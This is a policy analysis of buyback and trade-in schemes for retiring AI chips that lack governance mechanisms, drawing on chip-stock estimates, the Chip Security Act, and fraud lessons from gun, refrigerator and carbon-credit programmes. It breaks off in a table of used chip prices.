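# Paying owners to retire AI chips that lack governance features: buybacks and trade-ins

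## AI chips without governance features, and the idea of paying to retire them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Most are installed in data centres, where thousands are wired together. The American company Nvidia dominates the market, and analysts use its H100 chip as the unit for measuring others. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese firm Huawei also design accelerators.

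Training an advanced model takes many AI chips, and very few factories can make them, so governments have come to see the chips as a way to control AI. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful ones to China since October 2022. Researchers and some members of Congress also want each chip to have a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature in or attached to the chip that lets an outside party verify or limit where or how the owner uses it. A governed chip has a working mechanism, and an ungoverned chip does not, usually because its owner bought it before anybody required one.

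Rules requiring governance features on AI chips apply at manufacture, sale or export. A new rule therefore doesn't affect the installed base, meaning all the AI chips already sold and still usable, as long as each chip stays in place with the same owner. One remedy is to pay owners to give up chips that lack these features. In a buyback, the owner surrenders a chip for cash, and the scheme destroys the chip or takes control of it. In a trade-in, the owner instead receives a new chip with governance features, or credit towards one. Writers on AI governance have suggested the idea, but nobody appears to have run such a scheme for AI chips, so the evidence on how one would work has to come from similar schemes for guns, cars and refrigerators.

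### What the mechanisms do

The mechanism closest to use is the location check. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a signed reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between them. A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most about 1,500 kilometres away, and in practice much closer. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares this "ping-based" method with inventory tools, video inspections and mailed-in hardware. It favours pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial" and says the debate has given too little attention to the method's weaknesses.

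*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes several other mechanisms, which concern what a chip does rather than where it is. A usage record is a cryptographically signed log that the hardware produces whenever a training run passes a set size. It shows how much computing took place and on which chips, but restricts nothing. An operating licence is a digital permit that the chip checks by itself, offline if necessary. If the permit expires without renewal, the chip slows down or stops. Gomes also proposes regular check-ins with a licensing authority; a chip that missed one would lose some capability but would not shut down. The most ambitious design, FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees), would seal a small supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure on the chip, and regulators could update its rules later. Gomes compares such mechanisms to door locks, which do not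 stop every burglar.

### How many chips there are, and who owns them

The most useful public count of AI chips comes from Epoch AI, a research group that estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' figures and press reports. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how inspectors might enforce an international AI agreement, uses this count to give a world total of 20.2 million "frontier AI chips". Epoch AI can trace 15.7 million of these to a named company. Another 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers, and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known firms and some unknown.

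The word "chips" is almost certainly a mistake, because Epoch AI reports its totals in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *FAQ* explains that analysts divide a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Two of the group's other figures fit this reading. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records an April correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5% of the total, which implies a total near 20 million. The group's smuggling estimate, discussed below, treats 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock, which implies a total of about 22 million.

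The 20.2 million figure measures computing capacity. The number of physical chips a scheme would have to collect is less certain and can be very different. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled hardware, for example, is 466,000 chips with the capacity of 663,000 H100s, because many of the chips are newer models. Paying per chip would therefore direct money to different machines than paying per unit of capacity.

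The stock is also growing fast. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the total had passed 15 million. The 20.2 million figure dates from later that year, and buyers have since received more chips, nearly all without governance features.

Ownership is lopsided. According to Epoch AI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle hold about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Many of the companies whose models the public knows, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, own very little and rent from these five or from specialist cloud firms. The remaining third is more scattered:

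- *Neoclouds*, smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI capacity. CoreWeave is the largest; Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are others, and there are at least dozens more.
- *"Sovereign AI" projects*, which governments outside the United States support but companies mostly own. They made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025.
- Firms that buy chips for their own use, and research bodies such as the US national laboratories.

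A scheme that pays owners could therefore cover most of the capacity with a handful of negotiations, but the rest would take hundreds or thousands. Even when the owner is known, the chips' location may not be. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has identified the facilities for only 15% of the total, though it was looking only for large ones. They think investigators could trace much of the unattributed capacity with more work, which would leave on the order of a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for.

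### The chips that went to China illegally

Some of that missing million is probably in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into the country by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

The researchers estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts outside China, with indictments and press investigations of chips diverted from legitimate channels. These allegations total nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, which the researchers adjust down for false or overstated claims and up for undetected cases. The second starts inside the Chinese grey market. It multiplies the number of sellers that reporters found by the volume each seems to handle, then adds an allowance for buyers who use no broker. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000,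 close enough to be somewhat reassuring.

The lower end of the researchers' range is much better supported than the middle or top. Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the alleged volume: the prosecution of Supermicro employees over $2.5 billion of servers, and a gap of about 50,000 chips between what the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported and what Nvidia later found in its data centres. The correction for undetected smuggling assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which is a guess informed by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The researchers say the evidence cannot settle whether the true rate is nearer 10% or 80%.

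### Does the old stock matter less each year?

People who accept all of these numbers still disagree about whether the installed base is a problem worth spending money on. Gomes thinks most of the problem will go away with time. If every new accelerator comes with a governance mechanism, the ungoverned share falls as new chips are sold, even if nobody collects the old ones. Suppose 20 million H100-equivalents are ungoverned when a rule begins, and manufacturers then sell 20 million governed ones a year. After three years the ungoverned share is 20 out of 80 million, or 25%. Gomes points to the phase-outs of leaded petrol and of chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Both set strict standards for new production and tolerated old equipment for years. He calls the gap left by existing chips "a genuine limitation, but not a fatal one".

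In the same example, though, 20 million units of ungoverned capacity remain after three years, minus any that have broken down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Aaron Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, focuses on that remaining amount. Under the treaty, inspectors would gather AI chips into monitored facilities. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, monitoring would begin at clusters of just 16 H100s, and training runs of more than 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation) would be banned. On this view, a hidden cluster of 16 old chips is as dangerous in a world of 80 million accelerators as in a world of 20 million. The risk depends on how many such clusters could exist, and 20 million H100-equivalents is enough for 1.25 million of them.

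Much of the disagreement is about how much computing a dangerous project needs. An H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second at its peak, so the time a hidden cluster would need to reach a given limit is that limit divided by the cluster's combined speed. The table gives this time for Scher and colleagues' limit of 10^24 FLOP and for the 10^27 FLOP that two other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's survey would prohibit. These are minimum times, because real training runs fall well short of peak speed.

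| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP | How visible, per Koopmanschap and Barten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | about 1 year | about 1,000 years | no outward sign |
| 1,000 | 6 days | 16 years | cooling equipment resembles a hospital's or supermarket's |
| 10,000 | 14 hours | 19 months | satellites can mostly find it, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | under 2 hours | 2 months | difficult to hide |

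If the dangerous threshold is around 10^27 FLOP, Gomes's patience looks reasonable. Scattered old chips would be close to harmless, and only an owner with something like 100,000 of them in one place could do much harm. Such owners are few and easy to spot. If the threshold is around 10^24 FLOP, Gomes's patience does not look reasonable, because a cluster far too small for a satellite to pick out could reach it in a week.

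The threshold is also falling, which weakens Gomes's argument. Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to keep falling as better algorithms get more out of each operation and as developers learn to train across weakly connected machines. An old chip does the same number of operations every year, but each one contributes more to training. A supporter of the shrinking-share argument could reply that defenders benefit from progress too, so a model trained on leftover hardware would face far better-equipped opponents. That may be right for some dangers, such as cyberattacks, but it is harder to believe for a weapon that needs to work only once.

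The environmental comparison is weaker than it first appears, because retiring some chips may not reduce harm in proportion to the number retired. Each old car burning leaded petrol did a small amount of damage, so having fewer of them reduced the total roughly in proportion. Chips can cause a large harm at once if one owner gathers enough of them in one place and runs something that nobody is monitoring.

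A buyback need not target all 20 million H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues worry about chips that nobody monitors, and a chip without governance features in a Microsoft data centre could still be monitored. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that owners would declare most existing capacity for inspection. They think equipment outside the chip, such as power and network meters, might verify what the chip is doing, although they call it an open question whether such methods cover every case. For owners who declare their chips, inspection is an alternative to retirement and is likely to be far cheaper. The case for paying is strongest for capacity held by small or unknown owners, which is at most a few million H100-equivalents and quite possibly about one million.

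### The Chip Security Act

As of 5 December 2026, no American law requires any of these mechanisms, but one probably will soon. Members of the House introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025) lists a committee vote of 42 to 0 in its favour. The Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, a defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of that bill.

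Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last obstacle to adding chip measures to the defence bill. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed news of his support on 3 December. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other bills, one restricting sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China and one covering chipmaking equipment. The leaders had not yet released the combined text, so the details below come from the version that Representative Bill Huizenga offered as an amendment to the House defence bill in June, and the final wording may differ.

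Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Commerce Department 210 days from enactment to report to Congress on possible mechanisms, 270 days to propose regulations and one year to issue a final rule. If the president signs the bill this month, the requirement would arrive around December 2027. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the 2025 draft allowed only 180 days, and calculates that stronger, second-stage mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment.

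The rule applies to an AI chip when someone exports it, re-exports it, or transfers it within a foreign country. A separate clause rules out any requirement on chips in the United States. The rule therefore doesn't affect most of the existing stock, since the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance, according to Epoch AI figures that Gomes cites. Abroad, coverage depends on whether a chip is exported or transferred, not on when it was first sold. A chip that reached a data centre in Malaysia in 2024 and stays with its owner would need nothing new. If the owner sells it to another Malaysian firm in 2028, the requirement would seem to apply.

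Another power might apply even to old chips that never move. Commerce could verify the ownership and location of a chip that "has been exported", a phrase that does not obviously exclude exports from before the Act. It could also keep a record of where each chip is and who uses it, which would help anyone running a buyback find the owners to approach. But the power is optional, and Rehman argues that Congress should have made it a duty.

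Compliance with the Act would not necessarily produce a chip with governance features. Instead of requiring any feature of the chip, Commerce could accept periodic inspections of the building, or a sworn statement from an American company that all its chips are present. The June text does not direct it to require a kill switch, a geographical lock or a physical change to the hardware. Commerce could still choose pings, but people have argued all year over whether they would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia staff telling him privately that of course the company could track its chips. Nvidia has not confirmed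 this.

### Which governed chips an owner can buy today

No manufacturer sells an AI chip with full governance features, such as usage records for a regulator, an enforceable operating licence or a FlexHEG enclosure. Some processors have secure zones that can prove to a remote party which software they are running, and Nvidia is extending the idea to its AI chips. These zones are meant for customers who want to protect their data, and Gomes notes that most working versions still depend on the central processor rather than the AI chip.

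The closest thing on the market to a chip with built-in governance features is monitoring software. Under a requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November, according to Faisal, neoclouds located outside the United States will have to run the company's Fleet Intelligence program, which can track processors for audits by the US government. An owner who traded old chips for new ones under that requirement would get a monitored fleet, but the requirement does not cover neoclouds in the United States or other kinds of buyer. Until manufacturers sell stronger governance features, a trade-in has little advantage over a cash buyback.

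Existing chips might also gain some governance features through updates to their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a chip, which manufacturers can revise after sale. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2024 design by James Petrie that would use firmware to impose offline operating licences, and Gomes expects that partial versions of other mechanisms could be added to older hardware. The ping option in the Chip Security Act also relies on software or firmware. Where such an update works, a government could pay owners to install it and let them keep their chips, which should cost a fraction of the price of buying the chips. The government would have to find the owners first, and holders of smuggled chips have no reason to come forward for an update that reports their chips' location.

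## The steps of a chip trade-in, and how each can be cheated

A scheme that pays owners to give up old AI chips has several steps. Officials decide which chips qualify and publish an offer. When an owner comes forward, they check that the chip belongs to that owner and still works. They take it away and either destroy it or refit it with a governance mechanism, then pay the owner or hand over a replacement that has one. Earlier schemes for guns, refrigerators and industrial gases went wrong at one or another of these steps, and some of the people who profited broke no rules.

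### What researchers have proposed for chips

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists "storage and compensation programs" among the ways a government could bring domestic chips under monitoring. The government could buy chips outright and move them into monitored facilities. It could also let owners keep their chips and use them for permitted work in such a facility, with cheap electricity as an inducement. It would buy broken chips at a lower price, so that it could certify their destruction and nobody could repair them for use somewhere unmonitored.

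The same proposal rates how useful each method would be for finding clusters of different sizes. It rates compensation "very useful" at 16 and 100 H100-equivalents and "somewhat useful" at 1,000, and gives no rating at 10,000 or above. Officials can find large sites through satellite pictures, sales records and inspections, and under the plan they would monitor every cluster above 10,000 on the first day. Clusters of between 16 and 100 would take until the second year. For checking on other countries, the proposal rates compensation only somewhat useful at every size from 16 up, presumably because a government that wanted to hide chips would also control the programme's records. The ratings are judgements made without a trial, but they fit the ownership figures, which make paying most attractive for small and unknown owners.

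Under this plan, keeping a cluster above the treaty's 16-chip limit outside a monitored facility would be illegal, and the payment would reduce the owner's cost of complying.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose that governments first use manufacturers' records to take a census of existing data-centre chips, then recall "some fraction" of them and retrofit the FlexHEG mechanism, the sealed supervising processor. They expect the census to cover a very high share of chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them and export rules already require sellers to keep records. They accept that it would miss some, since a government could pressure companies to falsify their records. Neither proposal cites a chip scheme already in operation or says how much an owner should receive.

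With the ordinary trade-in added, that makes five variants:

| Variant | What happens to the old chip | What the owner gets | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright purchase | The government destroys it or runs it in a monitored facility | Cash | The owner can spend the cash on more ungoverned chips |
| Trade-in credit | The scheme destroys it | A governed chip, or money off one | The owner may hold old and new chips during the changeover |
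| Recall and refit | Technicians add a mechanism and send it back | The same chip, perhaps with a fee | No manufacturer sells a full retrofit |
| Monitored storage | The owner keeps it in an approved building | Cheap electricity or space | The owner can leave when the subsidy ends |
| Broken-chip purchase | The scheme destroys it | A reduced price | The chip might never have run again |

Cheap electricity gives owners only a weak incentive to move their chips. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so it uses roughly 6,100 kilowatt-hours in a year of continuous running, which costs about $610 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or $31,000 each. Free power would therefore be worth about 2% of the purchase price each year. That might sway an owner who was nearly willing to move a cluster, but it would hardly cover the cost of the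 move.

### Deciding which chips qualify

Governments already have a working definition of an AI chip from American export controls. Aarne and Petrie think the October 2023 version covered the right products, since buyers stopped finding legal ways around it and turned to smuggling. Consumer graphics cards are harder to classify, because Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them, partly because recalling the cards already sold looks impractical. A buyback would have to make the same exemption or face claims from a very large number of gamers.

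Claims for items that nobody thought to list are harder to handle. Australia's 1996 buyback, which collected about 640,000 newly banned guns in a year, received such claims almost at once. According to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997), the law allowed the federal government to reimburse states for self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns. People also brought in machine guns, rocket launchers and other weapons that the states had already banned. In June 1996, one territory had asked for the draft guidelines to state whether an illegally held gun would qualify, but nobody changed the draft.

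When the states asked what to do, an office in the Attorney-General's Department told them, without consulting senior officials or checking the Act, that the federal government would pay for all prohibited firearms. The auditors estimated that at least A$7.5 million of the A$304 million in compensation went on weapons and parts that the Act did not cover. That was only about 2.5%, but Parliament had to pass a second Act in October 1997 to put the payments right.

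The guidelines had a price list for whole guns but none for spare parts, which officials were to value case by case. One dealer then claimed about A$2 million for five tonnes of machine-gun parts and was paid. Officials decided afterwards to pay the full rate only for "commercial quantities" and scrap value for the rest. The department couldn't tell the auditors how much it had spent in total on bulk parts.

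AI hardware can be split into parts in much the same way. Repair shops and dealers hold bare processors, boards with failed memory and half-stripped servers, and a rule that accepts "any H100" leaves unclear which of these count. If the scheme pays per processor, a shop has an incentive to turn in parts it couldn't otherwise sell.

Smuggled chips are like the machine guns that were already banned before Australia's buyback. Victoria, Tasmania and Queensland paid for those guns. South Australia and Western Australia paid only for newly banned weapons, though people there still handed in some already-banned ones for nothing. The auditors thought the government could have paid for illegal weapons openly, under a law that covered them, or offered an amnesty without payment. An amnesty costs little, but an owner who can resell a smuggled chip for thousands of dollars has far more reason to refuse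 it than someone with an old mortar.

### Making the offer

Ministers wanted uniform prices in Australia's gun buyback so that owners would not take their guns to whichever state paid most. Officials based the price list on magazine advertisements, importers' prices and the advice of leading retailers. It began with about 340 models, and state officials suggested some 200 more, but there was no agreed way to add a model for all states at once. In April 1997 the Northern Territory paid about A$20,000 each for Second World War aircraft cannon, while Queensland paid about A$2,500 for the same type. The territory had faxed the responsible office about the cannon, but the office lost the fax. The Australian National Audit Office's summary lists the territory's purchase as 22 cannon for A$460,000, but its report later gives 23 for about A$440,000.

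The valuation date worked better. Ministers based payments on what each gun was worth in March 1996, the month before the Port Arthur massacre that led to the ban, so nobody could raise the payment for a rifle by advertising it at a higher price once the scheme was in the news.

Even a fair price can cause trouble if people expect the buyback. Mullin (2001) argued in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?* that they might. As Reuter and Mouzos (2003) explain the argument in *Australia*, a buyback acts as a price support, because anyone thinking of buying a gun knows they can always get at least the buyback price for it, which makes owning one less of a financial risk. Each programme lasts only weeks or months, but running one suggests that there may be another.

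Suppose a company pays $30,000 for a chip and expects to sell it for $5,000 after three years, so that owning it costs $25,000. If the company instead expects a government to offer $12,000 for such chips, the cost drops to $18,000, and some companies that would not have bought at the higher cost will now buy. *Have U.S. Gun Buyback Programs Misfired?* (Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson, 2021) lists two further effects, which it also traces to Mullin. Owners may use the money to buy newer and more effective guns, and repeated buybacks may lead people to stockpile because they expect stricter laws to follow.

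A federal agency raised a cruder version of the problem in 1974, when Baltimore's police commissioner asked for money to continue the city's offer of $50 for any gun. The agency refused, pointing out that people could buy a gun for less than $50 and hand it in at a profit. The Macmillan economics textbook by Cowen and Tabarrok gives a related example about Washington, D.C., where low-quality guns sell for $84 and sellers elsewhere can supply almost any number at that price. A city buyback there draws in guns from outside without changing the local price, so residents keep buying as many guns as before.

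Manufacturers can also respond to a buyback by replacing what it removes. *Gun Buybacks and Firm Behavior* (Goering, 2011) models a monopolist gun maker whose customers expect a future buyback. If the maker can credibly commit to its current buyers, it makes enough new guns after the buyback to replace every one the government destroyed. If it can't, it replaces half. The model has only two periods and one firm, so the exact fractions mean little for a real market. Still, a firm with market power has a reason to replace what a buyback removes, and Nvidia has a great deal of market power.

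How much this matters for chips depends on the replacements. If every replacement had a working governance mechanism, a refilled stock would be no problem, and might even be the aim. But the Chip Security Act would not cover chips in the United States, so an American owner who took cash for old chips could lawfully spend it on faster ungoverned ones. Unlike the supply of cheap guns to Washington, the world's supply of an old chip model is fixed once factories stop making it. Buying chips brought in from abroad to claim the money would therefore still reduce the number of ungoverned chips in the world, though the taxpayers funding the scheme may not have meant to pay for them.

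The arguments about guns are mostly theoretical, but there is firmer evidence from chemical plants that people will make more of something when paid to destroy it. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, plants in some countries could earn tradable credits for destroying waste gases. Two of these gases, HFC-23 and sulphur hexafluoride, warm the atmosphere so strongly that a plant earned thousands of credits for each tonne it destroyed. According to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*, a 2015 study of Russian plants by Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that the amount of waste gas rose dramatically between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

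Ordinary growth does not easily explain the rise. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that the plants' main output did not rise to match, and that the credits could be worth more than it cost to make the main product. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that in 2011 three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents and then increased gas production to unprecedented levels. The plants did destroy the gas they claimed credits for, so an inspector who checked only the destruction would have found nothing wrong.

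Until a governance rule takes effect, a manufacturer may legally keep selling ungoverned chips, such as H100s, to customers who know that a buyback is coming. A repair shop can also turn a worthless board into an eligible one. If the payment is higher than the cost of producing one more eligible unit, people can profit by making or repairing chips just to turn them in. That cost could be quite low for a repaired board.

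### Checking the chip and its owner

Somebody has to inspect each chip and decide whether it qualifies, and how that person is paid matters a lot. Blonz (2018), in *The Welfare Costs of Misaligned Incentives*, studied a programme in which the utility Southern California Edison gave low-income households new refrigerators. A household qualified if its oldest working refrigerator was made in 1992 or earlier, because federal efficiency standards tightened in 1993. Contractors visited each home, worked out the refrigerator's year of manufacture from its serial number, and reported it.

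In 180,105 visits between January 2009 and September 2012, contractors recorded about 12,000 refrigerators from 1992 and just over 4,000 from 1993. When the programme moved its cut-off to 1998, the excess at 1992 disappeared in the same month, and a new one formed at 1998, with almost 6,000 refrigerators against about 3,000 from 1999. Households are very unlikely to have caused this, since nobody had advertised the cut-off. Blonz used the rule change to work out what honest reports would have looked like, and estimates that 13.8% of households qualified. Contractors had passed 27.3%, so about half of the replacements broke the rules.

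Contractors misreported more often when they stood to gain more. They earned $224 for each refrigerator they replaced and $25 for fitting light bulbs in a home that qualified. Eleven firms both inspected and replaced refrigerators. A false report was worth an average of $123 to them after costs, and they misreported 19% of the households they enrolled. Another eleven firms only inspected, so they stood to gain just the $25. Their incentive was about four-fifths smaller, and their misreporting rate was about three-fifths lower, at 7.8%.

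In Blonz's model, a contractor who both inspects and replaces approves a share Z = (g + d)/γ of the households that do not qualify. The profit on a replacement is g, the payment for finding a household eligible is d, and γ measures how costly lying is, including the risk of getting caught. A contractor who only inspects makes no profit on replacements, so the share is d/γ. Doubling the money at stake doubles the lying in the model unless the risk of getting caught also rises.

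The published version, *The Costs of Misaligned Incentives* (Blonz 2023), estimates that each unqualified replacement cut the programme's benefits by $106 and saved 30% less electricity than a proper one. Without the misreporting, the programme would have gained $60 per replacement. The utility's audits checked that the household had received a new refrigerator, but the contractor had already taken the old one away, so nobody could check its age.

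A chip trade-in could easily have the same problem. The obvious inspectors are the dealers and server companies that would sell the new chips, and they would earn far more than $224 on each sale. They would be tempted to accept an old chip that missed the cut-off by a few weeks, just as the contractors were tempted to accept 1993 refrigerators.

Chips have the advantage that their identity is easier to prove. Nvidia builds a unique cryptographic key into each H100 at the factory. An inspector can have the chip sign a message with that key and check the result against the manufacturer's records. This catches forged labels and confirms the date of manufacture without anyone having to type it in. The check works only if the chip runs, so it can't verify broken chips.

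If the scheme pays much more for a working chip than for a broken one, somebody will repair broken chips to collect the difference. Suppose it pays $10,000 for a working chip and $1,000 for a broken one, and a repair costs $3,000. Repairing a chip then earns $6,000 more than handing it in broken, and the government pays full price for a chip that would otherwise have gone unused. To prevent this, the gap between the two prices has to be smaller than the cost of a typical repair, but if the prices are almost the same, the scheme pays nearly full price for broken chips.

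The program also needs to check who owns the chips. Reuter and Mouzos point out that a buyback can encourage theft, because a thief gets paid more quickly and safely than on the illegal market, even if the price is lower. Chips raise an extra difficulty, because the company running them may lease them or have pledged them to a lender, and so may not be free to give them up.

### Taking custody and destroying the chip

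Between surrender and destruction, someone other than the owner holds the valuable chips and could resell them. The Australian National Audit Office examined this stage for surrendered guns in the Australian Capital Territory. An anonymous complaint in mid-1996 had alleged that someone resold a surrendered gun. The police force's own auditors looked for ways that staff could "recycle" guns and found only minor faults in the paperwork.

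The national auditors then checked the records of about 3,350 surrendered weapons. In 76 cases, or about 2%, the records did not clearly show that the gun had been sent for disposal. The auditors traced all 76. Some were on a different destruction list, and the police had kept others for training, display or ballistic reference. One gun that the government had paid for was still in the registry because of a clerical error. The auditors found no fraud.

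That is a good result, but it came from a small territory, and only after someone had searched for each missing gun. Chips would be more tempting to steal, because they are small, worth thousands of dollars each and easy to resell. If 2% of 10,000 surrendered H100s went missing, the 200 missing chips would be enough for twelve clusters of 16.

Officials also have to decide what counts as destroyed. Cutting up a server's case leaves its chips working, and a repair shop may be able to replace connectors removed from a board. The processor itself has to be damaged beyond repair, just as the American car trade-in scheme of 2009 made dealers ruin the engine. Aarne and Petrie similarly suggest that owners of future FlexHEG devices send broken ones to a trusted facility for destruction.

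Buying chips outright for use in a monitored facility keeps useful hardware running, but people must trust the government that holds it. Under a treaty, other countries would want to see the chips for themselves. Recalling and refitting chips has a similar weakness, because the technicians who install the governance mechanism could leave a way around it. Aarne and Petrie propose safeguards for factories that would also suit a refit workshop. An organisation that did not build the device would test it, managers would assign devices to test sites at random, and tamper-evident packaging would protect them in transit.

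### Paying the owner

Payment goes wrong mainly when records do not match. In Australia's gun buyback, one territory's police database could not identify duplicate records by serial number until August 1997, when the scheme was nearly over. The Australian National Audit Office had advised in August 1996 that every state should finish with an audited return reconciling the guns acquired, paid for and destroyed. A year later, the Attorney-General's Department still hadn't settled how to do this. A chip scheme that crosses borders would create more opportunities for double claims, since an owner could claim payment for the same chip in two countries.

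A trade-in has its own timing problem. A cloud company can't switch off its old servers and wait several months for new ones, so it will ask for the governed chips first. For a while it will have both, and more capacity than before the scheme began. If it never hands over the old chips, the government will have subsidised an expansion. In the Californian programme, the contractor took the old refrigerator away when installing the new one, and a data centre would need some equivalent.

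### Rules that would close the gaps

Most of these abuses have a fairly cheap remedy if officials think of it before the scheme opens.

| Step | Abuse | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Parts and unlisted models arrive in bulk | Accept complete boards from a closed list of models, pay scrap value for anything else, and let one office add models for everybody |
| Offer | People make, import or buy chips in order to surrender them | Require proof that the chip was sold, and that the claimant owned it, before the first announcement |
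| Offer | Buyers count on another round | Hold one round, and lower the payment each month |
| Checking | Inspectors pass chips that do not qualify | Pay inspectors a flat fee, bar them from selling replacements, and record the evidence before the chip moves |
| Custody | Surrendered chips return to the market | Destroy them in front of a witness from another organisation |
| Payment | Owners claim twice, or keep their old chips | Pay only against a destruction record in a shared register |

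In a trade-in, officials could use the operating licences described earlier to make owners hand over their old chips. The replacement chips would arrive with a licence that lasts, say, 90 days, and officials would renew it only after the old chips had reached the destruction site. Until manufacturers sell chips with enforceable licences, officials would have to require a deposit instead.

The ownership cut-off is the most effective of these rules and also has the biggest drawback. It stops people from buying chips to collect the payment, but it leaves out every ungoverned chip sold between the announcement and the day the governance rule takes effect. The world's stock of AI computing capacity grew by more than 5 million H100-equivalents in part of 2026 alone, so a one-year gap would leave out a lot of hardware. Officials could shorten the gap or require sellers to take back chips from that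 period at their own expense. The second option would also remove the manufacturer's reason to rush out ungoverned stock.

Inspection can be much stricter than it was for refrigerators. Australian states got an independent valuation for any weapon worth more than A$2,500, and almost every data-centre chip in the scheme would be worth more than that. Testing every chip would cost little compared with the payment, and a second team would then only have to recheck a random sample of the first team's work. If inspectors check a share p of items at random, the chance that they catch at least one of n bad ones is 1 − (1 − p)^n, a formula Aarne and Petrie use for factory testing. With a 5% recheck, an inspector who passes 10 false chips has a 40% chance of getting caught, and one who passes 60 has a 95% chance. An inspector who passes a single false chip has only a 5% chance, so the fine would have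 to be at least 19 times the bribe to cancel the expected gain.

Requiring strict proof of ownership also shuts out the people whose chips matter most, such as holders of smuggled H100s, who have no invoice to show. Reuter and Mouzos note that American gun buybacks offer anonymity because people with illegal weapons would otherwise be less likely to come. A separate channel could accept smuggled chips anonymously, using the factory key to confirm the model and date. To avoid funding more smuggling, it would have to pay less than a smuggler spends to obtain another chip. At that price, many holders would probably get more by selling to someone else.

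## What an owner would have to be paid

An owner's reservation price is the lowest payment the owner will accept for giving up a chip. A buyer who offers less won't get the chip, and one who offers far more spends money that could have bought other chips.

Somebody who surrenders a chip loses the chance to sell it and the chance to go on using it. Nobody can do both with the same chip, so the loss is whichever is worth more. An owner who would have kept the chip also has to switch it off and move its work elsewhere, a cost that an owner about to sell would have faced anyway. In a trade-in the owner gets something useful back. In symbols, the reservation price is

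P = max(S, E + D) − V

where S is the chip's resale value, E is the present value of its future earnings after power, hosting and repairs, D is the cost of downtime and moving the work, and V is what the replacement is worth to the owner. In a cash buyback V is zero.

E is the present value of the chip's net earnings over its remaining years. If those earnings are N₁ dollars in the first year and N₂ in the second, and the owner could earn a yearly return r on other investments, then E = N₁/(1 + r) + N₂/(1 + r)² and so on. A company that runs its own models on its chips collects no rent, but it would have to rent similar capacity if it gave them up, so market rents are a fair guide to its loss too.

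### What chips sell and rent for in late 2026

A government buyback of old AI chips would compete with buyers in the resale market. In July 2026 a broker called Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used A100s and H100s, Nvidia's leading data-centre chips of 2020 and 2022. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), buyers had asked the broker for anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips.

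Most of the resale prices below come from *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (Laurent, 2026), a survey of dealers, brokers and online forums. The H100 comes as a module for eight-chip servers or as a card that plugs into an ordinary server. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

| Chip | Used price, mid to late 2026 | Rent per hour, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 40 GB of memory | $2,000–4,000 from individuals, about $7,800 refurbished | $1.35–1.59 |
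| A100, 80 GB | $7,000–9,500 | $1.35–1.59 |
| H100 card | $16,000–20,000 | from $2.25 |
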